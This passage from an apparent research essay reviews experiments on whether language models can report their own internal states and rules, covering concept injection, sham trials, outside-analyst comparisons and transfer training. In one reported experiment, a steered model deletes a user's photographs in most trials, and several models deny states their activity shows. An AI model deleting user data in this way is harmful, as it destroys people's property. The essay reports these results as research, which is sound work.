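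Researchers would also need sham trials, in which they change nothing, and trials in which they make a random change that disrupts the model's output about as much as the real change does. If a model reports a new rule in 60% of real trials but also in 55% of sham trials, its reports are weak evidence that it can identify the rules it follows.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) shows why both results matter. The researchers steered models by adding vectors to their internal activity. Vectors based on descriptions of a risk-taking or cautious character changed what the models said about themselves, but did not reliably change their choices in any of 40 combinations of method, model and task. Vectors based on the models' own choices changed their behaviour but had only weak and inconsistent effects on their self-reports. Vectors based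 on instructions for the task often changed both. We would expect the first two results if a model stores its self-description separately from the habit it describes.

Kutsyk and Zieliński added the internal trace of a trained habit back into the model while it described itself. This made the model more likely to mention the habit in only one of three cases, where the habit involved German cities. That model's trace seems to have contained more specific information about the habit than the other two did.

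The best-known experiments of this kind concern single concepts. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could notice a concept that he had inserted into their activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes the method:

1. He recorded a model's activity when a user asked it about a word, such as *dust*, and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference is a vector for the concept.
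2. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into it and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. On some trials, he added the vector while the model read the question and answered.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said it detected a thought and correctly named it before otherwise mentioning the word. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. On 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect an injected thought. Injecting concepts also did not make it say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the successes.

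Most trials still failed. With the vector for *ocean*, the model denied detecting anything and added "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected its words without leading to a correct report. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only the detection and the name of the concept, not the model's descriptions of how the thought felt.

In another of his experiments, he put an irrelevant word, such as *bread*, into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that, rather than asking it to look for an injection. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he injected the vector for *bread* into its activity from before the reply, it more often accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, not just on the text.

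Later work distinguished detecting an injection from identifying its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could detect that something had happened without identifying it, and often guessed common words such as *apple*. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the two abilities to largely different parts of the model Gemma3-27B. The base version reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Models learned to tell these cases apart when trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when trained on good answers alone.

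Part of the remaining failure comes from what models learn to say about themselves. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Šekrst similarly found that a late stage of OLMo 2's training suppressed its claims to be conscious. *Latent Introspection* reports that a model denied injections although its internal activity contained a clear sign of them, which weakened in the last layers. Accurately explaining to the model how AI introspection works raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with 0.6% more false positives. These results suggest that a model's ordinary answer can understate what it can report.

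Ferrara (2026) got a much more negative result in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. He added a vector that earlier researchers had associated with pain to three open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, while they did ordinary tasks. He then asked the models whether anything had changed, and the possible answers were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

In the two smaller models, he tested 36 combinations of model version, question wording and vector strength. In 35 of these, the models never named pain. In the remaining one, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, but it also named pain in 3 of the same 120 when shown only the text it had written under the vector's influence. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, named pain in none of 2,880 trials with a vector added. False alarms were below 1% in the unmodified smaller models, and the unmodified 32-billion-parameter model never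 reported a change.

Ferrara also tested a version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen that other researchers had trained not to deny having feelings. With one wording of the question, it reported a pattern with no emotional character in 90% to 96% of trials, even when he had injected nothing. Without the sham trials, this might have looked like successful detection.

The information was still inside the models. A probe could tell pain from sadness at least 98% of the time, and the vector also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector and 16% to 29% with the sadness vector. When Ferrara kept the pain vector active during the question and answer, at about the strength the earlier researchers had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports.

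This fits the explanation that a model can have a state that the part producing its reports cannot access. One weakness is that *pain* may be the wrong name for the vector. When Ferrara used it to steer Llama's writing, the model called itself things like guilty or stupid but never mentioned physical pain. But a wrong name would not explain why the models usually reported no change at all. Lindsey's result does not contradict this one, because Lindsey tested larger models and mostly ordinary words.

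Even if a model could detect injected concepts perfectly, that would not show that it can report a rule. *Bread* is a single concept that the model already has a word for, and it is active at a particular moment. A rule such as "add *-ne* if the noun ends in u" connects many possible nouns with their endings, and the model may apply it without anything unusual happening. Similarly, a person can notice that she is thinking about bread without knowing why she pronounces *dogs* with a z.

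Martorell and Bianchi found that asking a model about a passing state changes the activity it is supposed to report, and they point out that asking people to report an emotion can change their physical response to it. Asking about a rule partly avoids this problem, because a question cannot change a rule stored in the model's weights, although it may affect whether the model uses the rule at that moment.

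### Comparing the model with an outside analyst

If an outside analyst can state a model's rule but the model cannot, the rule can be put into words, so its form does not fully explain the model's failure. If the model's statement is better than the analyst's, that is evidence that the model has privileged access to the rule. The comparison is most informative where the two statements predict different behaviour.

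Suppose a model chooses between hotels. An analyst studies some of its choices and concludes that noise counts twice as much as price. In a new conversation, the model says that noise counts three times as much. To compare these rules, researchers need hotels on which they disagree. If hotel A is better by one unit of quiet and worse by 2.5 units of price, its score relative to hotel B is:

- analyst's rule: (2 × 1) − (1 × 2.5) = −0.5, so the model should choose B
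- model's own rule: (3 × 1) − (1 × 2.5) = +0.5, so the model should choose A

Suppose the researchers find 40 such pairs, and the model's choices follow its stated rule on 28 of them. If neither rule predicted better, we would expect about 20, and the probability of 28 or more would be 0.8%. A result of 12 would instead show that the analyst knew the rule better than the model did, as a linguist may know a speaker's grammar better than the speaker does.

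The fairest analyst is a copy of the same model from before it learned the rule, with the choices in its prompt. A stronger model might beat the self-report because it is better at mathematics, and a weaker one might lose because it writes bad descriptions. Researchers should also vary how many choices the analyst can study. An analyst given thousands could recover the weights almost exactly, and no self-report could beat it, but even a poor self-report might beat an analyst given only ten. A useful measure would be the number of choices an analyst needs to match the model's own description.

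Researchers have made similar comparisons without using stated rules. Song and colleagues used near-identical models to test judgments of sentences, and Blandfort and Pawar gave another model the same records of past behaviour. Neither study found a clear advantage for self-report, though Morris and colleagues found an advantage in people choosing homes and films. No published study appears to have compared a language model's stated grammar rule with an outside analyst's rule on new sentences where the two rules give different results.

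### Training self-report on one kind of rule and testing another

If models report badly because they lack practice, training them to report some rules should help them report others. The crucial choice is what to leave out of the training. Researchers could train a model to report how it weighs the features of hotels and then test it in three steps of increasing difficulty:

1. the weights of a new character choosing between hotels
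2. a rule with a condition, such as preferring cheap hotels only in winter
3. the plural rule it follows in an invented language

Success on the first step alone might mean only that the model had learned to turn one kind of internal information into numbers. Success on the plural rule would be much better evidence that lack of practice was the obstacle. If the model still followed the plural rule but couldn't report it, that would favour the view that each kind of rule needs its own connection to speech. The researchers should train the model only to report, then measure its behaviour again in case the training has changed the rule.

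*A Test for Language Model Consciousness* proposed an early version of this design. Researchers would train a model to answer many kinds of questions about itself, test it on whole categories left out of training, and compare it with a second model trained to answer the same questions about the first.

The existing results mostly concern the easiest step. For example, Plunkett and colleagues' models learned to report some characters' weights and also got better at reporting those of other characters. Singh and colleagues note that such models may only be retrieving a stored self-description, and Shenoy and colleagues say future work would have to test whether their adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

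Ferrara's study contains a stricter test of transfer. He trained adapters to report six injected states: pain, fear, joy, *ocean*, *bread* and a random vector. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen then reported these correctly on every new task. But when the question was worded the same way, it correctly named five states left out of the training in only 0% to 6% of trials, and Llama named none of them. Qwen labelled sadness as "pain" every time and anger as "fear" in 70% of trials. It had apparently learned labels for particular patterns and extended them to similar patterns.

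With a different wording, however, Qwen correctly named anger in 51% of trials. In "Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness", training a single added vector raised Gemma's detection rate by 75 percentage points on concepts left out of the training, without increasing false alarms. A change this small probably let the model use an ability it already had, whereas Ferrara's adapters may have taught a new set of labels. To find out which of these happens with rules, researchers would need to vary how much the training can change the model and see whether a very small change is enough for it to report a new kind of rule.

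No published study appears to have trained models to report their preferences or habits and then tested whether they could state a rule of grammar. The invented plural would suit this test well, because one cannot tell from the training examples which of the two rules a model has adopted.
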